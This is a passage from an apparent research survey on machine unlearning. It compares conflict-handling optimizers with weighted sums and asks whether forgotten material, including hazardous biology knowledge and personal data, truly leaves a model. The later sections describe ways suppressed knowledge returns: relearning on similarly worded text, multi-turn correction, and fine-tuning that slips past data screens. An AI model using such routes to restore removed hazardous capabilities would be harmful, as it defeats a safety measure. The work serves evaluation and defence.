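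CAU could stop protecting the people whose predictions unlearning is most likely to spoil. Liu and colleagues recognize that these people's rows still matter in the evaluation. But a retrained model would have learned from these rows, so agreement with the retrained model is a fair test only if it is measured separately on them.

CAU is also poorly suited to few-shot unlearning because it needs an accurate description of the forgotten group to find its neighbors. If the forget set is a single row, that row's distance from itself is zero, so the cutoff is zero and only exact duplicates lose protection. With five rows, the standard deviations are rough estimates.

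### Contradictory replacement texts

Another kind of conflict can arise within the forget data. Counterfactual training gives the model a definite target by teaching it an invented answer in place of the true one. But a generator that writes the replacement texts one by one may invent different answers to the same question. Suppose half of the texts say that a character grew up in Leeds and half say York. The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each city a probability of one half. At that point the gradients from the two sets of texts are exactly opposed, since any probability one city gains comes from the other.

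Removing one set of texts eliminates the conflict and lets the loss fall to zero. Direct contradictions like this are fairly easy to filter out, but implied ones are harder. If the replacement texts give Ginny Weasley new parents and the retained texts still describe her as Ron's sister, each text makes sense alone, and a filter that compares answers to identical questions would keep both.

Filtering the false answers for consistency makes training easier but doesn't make them a more appropriate target. A model retrained without the original texts would have no particular tendency to answer Leeds, so the better the unlearned model learns this replacement, the more clearly it differs from the retrained reference.

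### When the aims exclude each other

Sometimes no update can serve both objectives. Suppose the retain objective requires the model to give a certain answer, the forget objective requires it not to, and both losses depend only on the probability $p$ of that answer. If the retain loss is $-\log p$ and the forget loss is $\log p$, their gradients are exactly opposed at every value of $p$.

When the two objectives' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both of UPGrad's projected gradients are zero, so it leaves the original model unchanged. In MUNBa, the two unit gradients cancel, and Wu and Harandi suggest adding a little noise to the gradients. The sum is then just the part of the noise perpendicular to both gradients. Unless this part is extremely small, the formula scales it to the usual length of $\sqrt{2}$, so the model takes a full-sized step in a random direction that helps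 neither objective.

With equal weights, LUR's two losses cancel, leaving only the look-ahead term, which now favors short gradients. For an answer whose probability depends on a single logit, the gradient is shortest when $p$ is close to 1, so LUR would raise the probability of the answer the model was supposed to forget. A larger weight on the forget loss could reverse this, but then the weight determines the outcome, as in any weighted sum.

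A compromise on $p$ would be of little use anyway, because a model that reveals a dangerous answer half the time has a 97% chance of revealing it at least once in five attempts.

The data methods avoid the deadlock between forgetting and retention because someone decides beforehand which takes priority. CAU prioritizes forgetting by dropping the retained example. In the method by Zhong and colleagues, the teacher's instruction specifies which questions to answer. If two instructions conflict on the same question, a shared format makes the conflict easier to see but does not resolve it.

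## Whether conflict handling beats a well-tuned weighted sum

Most methods for handling gradient conflict compute a separate gradient for each loss, while a weighted sum needs only one backward pass and a well-chosen retain weight $\lambda$. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks together, have debated since 2022 whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

### The objection from multi-task learning

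Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and other specialized optimizers with the plain sum of the task losses. They ran every method in the same code and used standard regularization, such as dropout and weight decay, to limit overfitting. They chose each model on validation data and scored it on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported only validation scores. The experiments included classifying two overlapping digits (10 runs), recognizing 40 attributes of celebrity faces (3 runs), analyzing street scenes, and controlling a simulated robot in 10 or 50 tasks.

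No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. On the celebrity faces, the confidence intervals largely overlapped, but PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average success rate was only slightly higher, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

Kurin and colleagues think the specialized optimizers help mainly by limiting overfitting. On the face data, the plain sum without regularization quickly drove every task's training loss toward its minimum, so gradient conflict was not what limited its performance. The specialized optimizers delayed overfitting, partly because they can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall. With two tasks, for example, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed. Kurin and colleagues call this a partial explanation and acknowledge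 that the plain sum may do worse on other problems.

They also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the loss weights at every step. In the two-weight example, the original PCGrad step is $1.3\,g_f + 2.2\,g_r$, which has the same direction as a weighted sum with $\lambda = 1.7$. Its only possible advantage over that sum is recalculating the weight during training.

### Harder problems and better weights

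Gama and Grassi (2025) repeated the comparison on harder problems in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tuning each method by grid search. They also tested fixed but unequal weights. The table shows the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

| | Equal weights, % | Chosen fixed weights, % | Best specialized optimizer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one digit, redrawing another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
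| Three street-scene tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

The best optimizers clearly beat equal weights, but fixed weights achieved 84%, 93% and almost 100% of their improvement. PCGrad was not among the best optimizers. It scored −8.2% on the digits, and Gama and Grassi left it out of the harder tests.

Finding the fixed weights took extra computation, because Gama and Grassi ran a specialized optimizer and averaged the weights it used. These averages could also be unreliable. On the molecules, weights from the optimizer's best learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%, so the table uses weights from a lower learning rate.

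Gama and Grassi attribute the optimizers' advantage to interference between tasks. The cosine they measured between each task's gradient and the average gradient was about 0.7 on the easy two-task problems, 0.45 with three street-scene tasks and 0.3 on the molecules. But perpendicular gradients of equal length would give 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven, and unequal lengths would lower these figures. The measurements may therefore reflect the number of tasks and gradient lengths more than conflict, and fixed weights can correct for length.

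Later work has moved toward simpler methods. *AutoScale* (2025) uses measurements such as gradient length and cosine to help choose the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) cites evidence that PCGrad and similar methods can even harm performance.

### Why unlearning might differ

A multi-task network usually starts with high losses on every task and can lower them together. In unlearning, the retain loss starts near its minimum, and the forget loss pushes the model away from that point. Gradient ascent's loss is unbounded, so the weighted sum has no minimum for any $\lambda$ as long as the model can separate the retain and forget sets. The result then depends on when training stops as well as on $\lambda$, and projection doesn't solve this problem.

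Xiao and colleagues argue that the two aims are also unequal, so methods designed to balance tasks can be unsuitable or even harmful. This is a good argument against giving both losses equal influence, but a weighted sum can weight them unequally through $\lambda$. Unlearning also has only one such weight to tune, so the search takes much less compute than it would for eleven tasks.

Even with a fixed $\lambda$, the retain term pushes back harder as damage increases. Suppose that the forget gradient has a constant size $g$ in some direction, and the retain loss curves upward from its minimum with curvature $h$. After the weights have moved a distance $\delta$, the retain gradient is $h\delta$. The two terms balance when $\lambda h \delta = g$, at which point the retain loss has risen by

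$$\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2 = \frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2 h}$$

Doubling $\lambda$ cuts this damage to a quarter, and the model can still forget along directions where the retain loss is flat. A baseline with too small a $\lambda$ can therefore do far more damage than the same method would with a well-chosen one. If $\lambda$ is too large, training becomes unstable unless the learning rate is also lowered.

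The right scale for $\lambda$ also depends on the losses, so there is no particular reason to treat a default of 1 as neutral. Reisizadeh and colleagues used 1,200 for RMU and 1 for NPO on WMDP, and 0.1 for SimNPO on MUSE.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows how much the retain weight can matter. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 for NPO increased MMLU from 50.3% to 58.3% and left the overall forget score at 20.0. For GradDiff, the amount of forgetting varied widely with the weight.

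### What a fair comparison needs

The weighted sum and the conflict-handling method should get equal tuning before they are compared, including a separate learning-rate search for each. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) re-evaluated nine methods on models that handle images and text, and found that shared settings can lead to contradictory rankings of the methods. It recommends a separate search for each method.

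The hyperparameter searches for each method should also be of similar size. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tried 150 configurations across ten methods, but only 9 for GradDiff, compared with 27 each for NPO and RMU. If changing the settings only added random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 27 runs would beat the best of 9 by about one point on average.

Tuning the weighted sum has to include a search over $\lambda$. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries seven values from 0.5 to 10 for GradDiff. The comparison should show the whole curve of forgetting against retention, because a single pair of scores isn't enough to tell a better method from one that forgets less.

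Each result also needs several seeds. Lanyon and colleagues found that repeating only the unlearning stage cannot generally make up for training just one original model. The methods should get equal compute. If projection makes an epoch 76% longer, as in the EUPMU experiments, the weighted sum should get a comparable amount of extra training or tuning.

Reisizadeh and colleagues partly meet the second condition, a sweep of the retain weight. They ran GradDiff with several values of $\lambda$ on the MUSE news articles and compared the resulting trade-offs with BLUR's. But BLUR used NPO's forget loss rather than GradDiff's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection. They also ran NPO with four values of $\lambda$ to study its gradients, but they reported forgetting and retention scores for only one.

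The BLUR paper also tuned the methods unequally, searching for BLUR's best settings but taking most of the baselines' settings from earlier papers. On the news articles, BLUR used a learning rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, while NPO used $10^{-5}$, a rate that the paper's tests had found too low for BLUR to forget while preserving utility. For the RMU losses on WMDP, BLUR weighted retention 800 times as heavily as forgetting before projection, compared with 1,200 times in ordinary RMU. This lower retain weight could partly explain BLUR's stronger forgetting. The paper reports no repeated seeds.

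Xiao and colleagues tried to match the methods' forgetting before comparing retention, which is better than comparing arbitrary pairs of scores. They varied the loss weights between 0.1 and 1.0 "when necessary" to match the baseline's forgetting, which suggests that the baseline often kept its default weights. Their trade-off plots show one result per method rather than a curve, and they report no repeated seeds. They acknowledge that computing separate gradients takes extra compute, but they don't give the baselines more compute to make up for it.

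Other papers meet different conditions. Zhou and colleagues report running times, average their classifier results over 10 trials, and plot trade-offs for image generators that forget Van Gogh's style and keep Picasso's. Wang and colleagues compare NPO with and without GRU at equal utility on one small model, and Patel and Qiu test LUR against a plain sum of the same losses. None of these papers appears to meet all five conditions.

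### The same baselines in three papers

RMU and NPO with a retain loss both use weighted sums, and three papers apply them to Zephyr-7B-beta on WMDP's biology task. Pal and colleagues had no conflict-handling method to promote.

| | WMDP biology, % ↓ | MMLU before, % | MMLU after, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Reisizadeh and colleagues | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| RMU, Pal and colleagues | 30.5 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
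| RMU on 5% of the articles, Pal and colleagues | 28.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| RMU, Xiao and colleagues | 28.0 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| NPO, Reisizadeh and colleagues | 42.5 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| NPO, Pal and colleagues | 25.9 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO, Xiao and colleagues | 30.5 | 59.8 | 38.2 |

RMU lowered general knowledge by one point in two of the papers and by almost ten in the third. Xiao and colleagues' version also forgot slightly more, but this can't explain the difference, since Pal and colleagues' version reached the same 28.0% and lost only 1.8 points.

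Reisizadeh and colleagues give one MMLU score for biology and cybersecurity together, which suggests that a single model unlearned both subjects. Xiao and colleagues ran the subjects separately, which should have made retention easier. They don't list their RMU settings, so the cause is unclear, but they probably chose poor settings for biology, since their RMU lost only two points of MMLU when unlearning cybersecurity.

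In its best biology result, SAGO reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28.2% and lost 2.4 points of MMLU, slightly more than RMU lost on the 5% subset. RMU's plain weighted sum can evidently match SAGO's balance of forgetting and retention on this task. This doesn't show that projection is useless, because the two methods use different forget losses.

NPO allows a closer comparison. NPO with SAGO had 30.0% accuracy on the hazardous questions and lost 3.8 points of MMLU. Pal and colleagues' plain NPO lost 4.4 points on the 5% subset but forgot more, with 27.5% accuracy. Their full-set version also beat BLUR with NPO on both measures, although BLUR may have had to forget two subjects. The untouched model's MMLU score varies by 1.7 points between papers, so small differences mean little, but the 14-point gap between the two NPO baselines is too large to dismiss as variation of this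 kind.

Two comparisons with RMU provide some evidence for BLUR's projection, though neither includes a sweep of RMU's retain weight. BLUR improved on RMU in its own paper, and in Xiao and colleagues' tests it raised RMU's MMLU score by 3.4 points with about the same forgetting.

### Large gains over a collapsed baseline

Xiao and colleagues report that SimNPO with a plain sum kept 44.6% of the original MMLU score, compared with 94.0% for PCGrad and 96.0% for SAGO. But random guessing would keep about 42%, so the three methods kept about 5%, 90% and 93% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

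Preventing the plain sum's collapse is useful, but a larger $\lambda$, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might also have prevented it. SAGO's MMLU gains were 17.8 to 30.7 points on biology but 4.1 to 11.7 points on cybersecurity, where the plain sums had not collapsed.

### Tests by other researchers

*MUBox* (2025) reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found limited reproducibility and inconsistent evaluations. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides a shared framework for language models and compares eight methods on ten measures. But as of December 2026, no neutral study seems to have compared conflict-handling methods with a fully tuned weighted sum. The closest evidence comes from researchers who used these methods as baselines for their own methods.

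*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested LUR on a classifier that had to forget 1% of its training data. The weighted-sum baseline is NegGrad+, which resembles GradDiff. The average gap also includes the result of a membership inference attack.

| | Forget set, % | Retain set, % | Test data, % | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 75.2 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 0 |
| Before unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 12.8 |
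| NegGrad+ | 90.8 | 97.4 | 69.1 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the rest | 75.6 | 92.0 | 66.7 | 7.0 |
| LUR | 74.4 | 77.2 | 61.4 | 11.3 |

LUR matched the reference on the forget set but lost almost 23 points on the retain set, which the method is supposed to protect. Its overall gap was about the same as NegGrad+'s, and ordinary fine-tuning did better than both.

GRU had a similar problem in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026). In one TOFU test with GPT-2 Medium, it reduced leakage of the forgotten material to 38.1%, the lowest of any method, but perplexity on the retained text was 79.1. The paper treats a perplexity above 10 as a warning sign of severe damage. Its own method had 46.8% leakage and a perplexity of 3.3. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) also includes PCGrad and GradDiff in its TOFU comparison, where its own method, ROSU, had the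 best overall score.

These results show that conflict handling does not reliably protect retained knowledge when other researchers test it. But LUR and GRU may have been poorly tuned in these tests, just as the weighted sums may have been in the papers that introduced conflict-handling methods.

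## Whether the forgotten material is gone

The comparisons between conflict handling and weighted sums mostly score a model's answers after unlearning. A good score could mean that the model has lost the material, or that the material is still in the weights but the model no longer produces it.

### Three claims and their tests

Someone who says that unlearning worked could be making any of three claims:

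- **The model no longer gives the answer.** Researchers check this with accuracy, the probability of the original answer, reworded questions and longer conversations.
- **The information is no longer in the model's internal representations.** The usual check is a probe, which tries to read the information from a hidden layer.
- **The material does not return after further training.** A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how much comes back.

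Low accuracy on the forget set is evidence only about the model's answers. The logit mask that Muizz and colleagues used as a baseline reduces accuracy on a class to zero without changing any earlier layer. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) describes the same limitation in a version of its own method that removes the class's direction from the features at prediction time. Because the weights don't change, the representations still encode the class and only the output is blocked. The full method therefore fine-tunes the last layers until the features have no component along that direction, although the class could still be separable along other directions.

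Probes and relearning tests both need a control. Muizz and colleagues found that a probe can detect a class even in a retrained reference model that never trained on it. A relearning test that uses the forgotten examples may simply teach them again. Researchers can put a retrained reference through the same test, or train the unlearned model on other data and see whether the forgotten material returns. Even with these controls, a failed recovery doesn't prove the material is gone, because a different test might recover it.

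### Recovering a class from a classifier

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) audited ten class-unlearning methods. Their audit changes only the classifier's final layer and uses no real images. If a forgotten class becomes recognizable again, the features left after unlearning must still separate it from the other classes. They ran the same audit on retrained reference models.

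The table shows ResNet-18's average accuracy on the forgotten class before and after the audit. NegGrad+ resembles GradDiff, while SCRUB and Bad Teacher train the classifier to follow a teacher network.

| | CIFAR-10, before, % | After, % | CIFAR-100, before, % | After, % | Tiny-ImageNet, before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
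| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 0.2 | 69.3 | 1.2 | 30.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 1.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 0.2 | 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 3.4 | 44.2 |

On CIFAR-10, DELETE and the retrained reference both have exactly 0% forget accuracy before the audit, so this metric does not distinguish them. After the audit, DELETE's classifier recognizes 95.2% of the forgotten class, compared with 32.7% for the reference. The reference's recovery comes from features it learned on other classes, so only DELETE's recovery beyond 32.7% suggests that unlearning left information about the class in the model.

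That excess depends heavily on the dataset. SalUn recovered far more than the reference on CIFAR-10 but less on the other two datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, only two of the ten methods recovered more than the reference on average. The audit also lowered the reference's accuracy on retained classes from 80.2% to 72.6% on CIFAR-100.

Dehghani and colleagues emphasize the worst case, reporting the most by which each method's recovery exceeds the reference's on any forgotten class. An auditor has good reason to look at the worst case, but the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ has a positive worst-case excess although its average recovery is below the reference's.

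Plots of the features are consistent with the scores. After NegGrad+ unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, the images from that class were scattered among the other classes, and the audit recovered 11.0% of them. After Bad Teacher unlearned the same class, the images still formed a tight cluster, and the audit recovered 99.8% of them.

### Forgotten names and familiar sentences

Language models can recover forgotten facts after training on text that doesn't contain them. An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR (unrelated to the bi-level method of the same name), concluded that recovery depends on how close the new text is to the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence structure matters more.

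They point out that the benchmark trained for longer on the more relevant texts, because those sets were larger. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as training on text about the books.

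Their main experiment uses TOFU's task of forgetting 5% of the authors, with Llama-2-7B. The test questions ask for a forgotten author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One relearning set contains other questions about the same authors. The other contains questions about the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. They measure the similarity of two sentences as

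$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

After gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, training on similarly worded questions about different authors restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names, while those about different authors restored some within a few updates. This is striking because the questions about the same authors can contain the names the model had to produce. The questions about different authors don't contain those names, and the authors are invented, so the restored names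 must have come from the weights.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute this to unlearning suppressing stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves. They found that the loss on the phrases grew faster than the loss on the names as unlearning went on. Training on similar sentences then restores the phrases, and the model can produce the names again.

The experiment doesn't fully separate wording from content, since the similar questions also ask for the same kind of fact. Changing the forget set gives better evidence. When GPT-4o rewrote the forget questions in varied forms, their similarity to the relearning questions fell to 0.22, and no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. Part of this improvement may come from deeper forgetting, because the varied questions also made unlearning faster. Average performance on the retained authors rose from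 0.16 to only 0.31, so both models were still badly damaged. This is a particular concern for few-shot unlearning, where the handful of examples may all have the same form.

### A second question

In most benchmarks, the model answers each question once. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, continued the conversation past the first answer with versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology. In one test they told the model when its answer was wrong and made it choose among the other three options. In another they only asked it to reconsider. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B, with gradient ascent and NPO run without a retain loss.

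| | First answer, % | Choice among the other three, % | After reconsidering, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| Original model | 66.9 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

In the middle column, the original model does worse than two of the unlearned models because it is tested only on the questions it got wrong the first time, which are the hard ones.

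After gradient ascent, the model appeared to be guessing, but when told that its first answer was wrong, it then chose correctly two thirds of the time. The feedback gave no biological information beyond ruling out one option, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Adding a retain loss made little difference.

Unlearning may instead have made the models favor one answer letter. On their first answers, three of the unlearned models scored exactly 24.90%, which is what one would expect if each nearly always chose the same letter. Their MMLU scores were also close to chance, so some of the apparent loss of general knowledge could be due to this preference. If so, very low MMLU scores after gradient ascent overstate both the forgetting and the damage.

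RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang suspect that "behavioral rigidity" is the reason, because the RMU version of Llama changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, compared with 99.8% for the original. But rigidity can't explain the results in the middle column, where the model had to change its answer and still did little better than guessing.

Another of their results does suggest that RMU suppresses the subject instead of removing it. The RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation that included hazardous biology questions, but rose to about 61% after one about sociology. The forgotten subject seems to trigger the scrambling, which spoils answers on other subjects.

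Earlier conversation alone restored less than correction did. The largest gain on the biology questions was 10 points, and the original Llama also gained up to 7 points from the same kind of context. All these tests use multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models, so results might differ for free-form answers.

### Other routes to a person

A model can retrieve a fact about a person from a name, a face, a document or a relative. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people with 24 images each and taught their profiles to six models that handle images and text. They then applied seven unlearning methods and asked the models 4,860 questions that had not appeared in training.

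The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL that had to forget five people. The method, MMUnlearner, here changes selected weights in the model's language part. "Untaught" is the model before it learned any profiles.

| | 4B untaught, % | 4B taught, % | 4B unlearned, % | 8B untaught, % | 8B taught, % | 8B unlearned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from a name, face or fingerprint | 10.5 | 98.6 | 44.8 | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 |
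| Identity from a fact, record or image | 20.9 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Link between two items about one person | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Reconstruction from several clues | 24.4 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 71.1 | 33.3 |
| Facts about retained people | 9.5 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 64.0 |

The smaller model forgot about half of the direct facts, but its ability to reconstruct a person from several clues did not fall. The larger model came close to its untaught state on three of the four tests, but it also lost over a third of the facts about people it should have remembered. Sun and colleagues say reconstruction remains effective in the larger model because it scored 33.3% on that test, higher than its scores for recalling facts (14.3%) and identities (20.0%). However, the untaught model already scored 28.9% on reconstruction, which means little of that ability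 came from the profiles.

They also found that lowering one risk can raise another, since the score for linking two items rose in the larger model. This evidence is weaker because the test contains only matching pairs, so a model that answers "yes" more often gets a higher score. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the linking score rose sharply for both forgotten and retained people, as it would if the model had become more likely to answer "yes" in general.

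The direction of the question made a clearer difference. Among associations that the larger model could originally answer correctly in both directions, it could still give the fact when asked about the person in 4% of cases, and the person when asked about the fact in 60%. For the smaller model, the figures were 40% and 100%. In some other model families the imbalance was reversed, so an evaluator has to test both directions.

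After gradient ascent or NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model still answered over 90% of direct questions about the people it was supposed to forget, so here both methods failed even the simplest output test. More information also tended to remain after requests to forget five people than after requests to forget one, with higher recovery in 16 of 20 comparisons.

### Which methods have faced these tests

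Among the few-shot methods, UnAct has the most complete set of tests. Muizz and colleagues used output scores, a probe and further training, and report that training on a few images of the forgotten class restored much of it after both UnAct and SSD. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned their coreset-unlearned language models on unrelated data, the hazardous knowledge sometimes returned.

There is less evidence for other few-shot methods. Song and colleagues did not test recovery after GFOES. The main results for ZeroUnlearn cover answers, paraphrases, neighboring facts and perplexity. Lin and colleagues also plot representations from one layer of Llama-3.2. After ZeroUnlearn, the forgotten facts form a new cluster away from their original positions, while after AlphaEdit and MEMIT they largely overlap with those positions. They take this as confirmation that the information has left the feature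 space. But ZeroUnlearn moves those representations by design, and if they all move together, the differences between them may survive and still identify each fact.

The main comparisons for GRU, EUPMU, SAGO, BLUR and MUNBa use answers, generated images or membership attacks, all of which examine outputs. Some of these tests are demanding, such as when MUNBa was tested with prompts designed to bring back nudity, or when Zhong and colleagues tried to get their model to answer by supplying the first words of the answer. But they don't show what further training would restore. LUR includes a limited version of that test in its training, with a penalty if one small training step on retained data would undo the forgetting. This is much weaker than a full relearning test.

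### Does protecting retained knowledge also protect the forgotten material?

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) defends a projection similar to GRU's by arguing that it removes only the part of the forgetting step that interferes with retention, and that the rest still lowers the forget loss. This answers the worry that projection stops the forget loss from falling, but it doesn't settle whether the material is gone.

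The forgotten material could survive in representations that it shares with retained knowledge. Consider a single layer with weights $W$ and an update $\Delta W$ that, as in PGU, leaves its output unchanged for all inputs in a protected subspace. Split the input for a forgotten fact into a part $s$ inside that subspace and a part $u$ outside it. After unlearning, the output is

$$(W + \Delta W)(s + u) = Ws + (W + \Delta W)u$$

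The update leaves the contribution of $s$ unchanged. If $s$ carries most of the information, the update has changed only a small, specific part of the response, and the rest of the network might still be able to recover the fact. This hypothesis could be tested directly by taking models with equal output scores, some unlearned with projection and some without, and comparing their representations and how much they relearn.

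The same algebra gives a reason to expect protected forgetting to last. When the model is later trained on retained data, the gradients for this layer lie inside the protected subspace, so they can't reverse $\Delta W$, although they can change the response to $s$. Unprotected forgetting lacks this separation, so training on retained data can repair the damage and restore the forgotten fact too. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, where the inputs to each layer shift during training.

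The closest experiments support the view that forgetting can last. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) did 50 unlearning runs and then gave each model the same further training. Forgetting that happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They attribute the reversible forgetting to damage to general representations, which further training repairs. In one of their examples, making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

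They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models. Within that limit, none of the standard methods they compared lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one point, so protecting retention left the knowledge accessible through ordinary questions. Their own method removes common directions from the layer inputs and gradients before it computes each update. They report that on Llama-3.1-8B, its reduction in accuracy, measured after further training, was over 30 times that of the best baseline.

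Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tested a conflict rule more directly. MUDMAN applies the forget gradient to a weight only if that gradient has the same sign as the retain gradient, which makes the method closely related to SAGO. It also takes its forget gradients from a copy of the model that has been relearning the material. The researchers tuned every version with hundreds of trials and scored it after further training, rejecting runs that damaged other abilities too much. The sign rule accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method built to resist relearning.

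This is evidence against the hypothesis on relearning, but the largest model had only about a billion weights. The sign rule may have helped by allowing more forgetting within the damage limit, without making that forgetting more durable. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell whether the capability is gone or just harder to recover. The question about representations therefore remains open, and SAGO and GRU might not do as well as MUDMAN.

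### When suppression is enough

Some owners don't need the material to be gone. Someone correcting the crossed 7s wants the right label, whatever the hidden layers contain. A company that serves a model only through its own interface may only need it to stop reciting a book or drawing a character. Suppression is enough for that if it still works when users reword their questions or ask follow-ups, but the tests by Pan and Wang show that this is not a safe assumption.

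The case is different when users can train the model further. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so the unlearning of hazardous knowledge needs to pass relearning tests before release. Hosted fine-tuning has a similar weakness. As Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out, a provider can screen training data for forbidden topics, but harmless text that shares the forgotten material's sentence structure is much harder to catch.

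Erasure requests are harder to judge, because the GDPR defines personal data by whether it relates to an identifiable person. Sun and colleagues infer that a test of erasure should check whether the remaining evidence can still identify that person. A model would fail this test if it refused to give someone's address but could still name the person who lives there.
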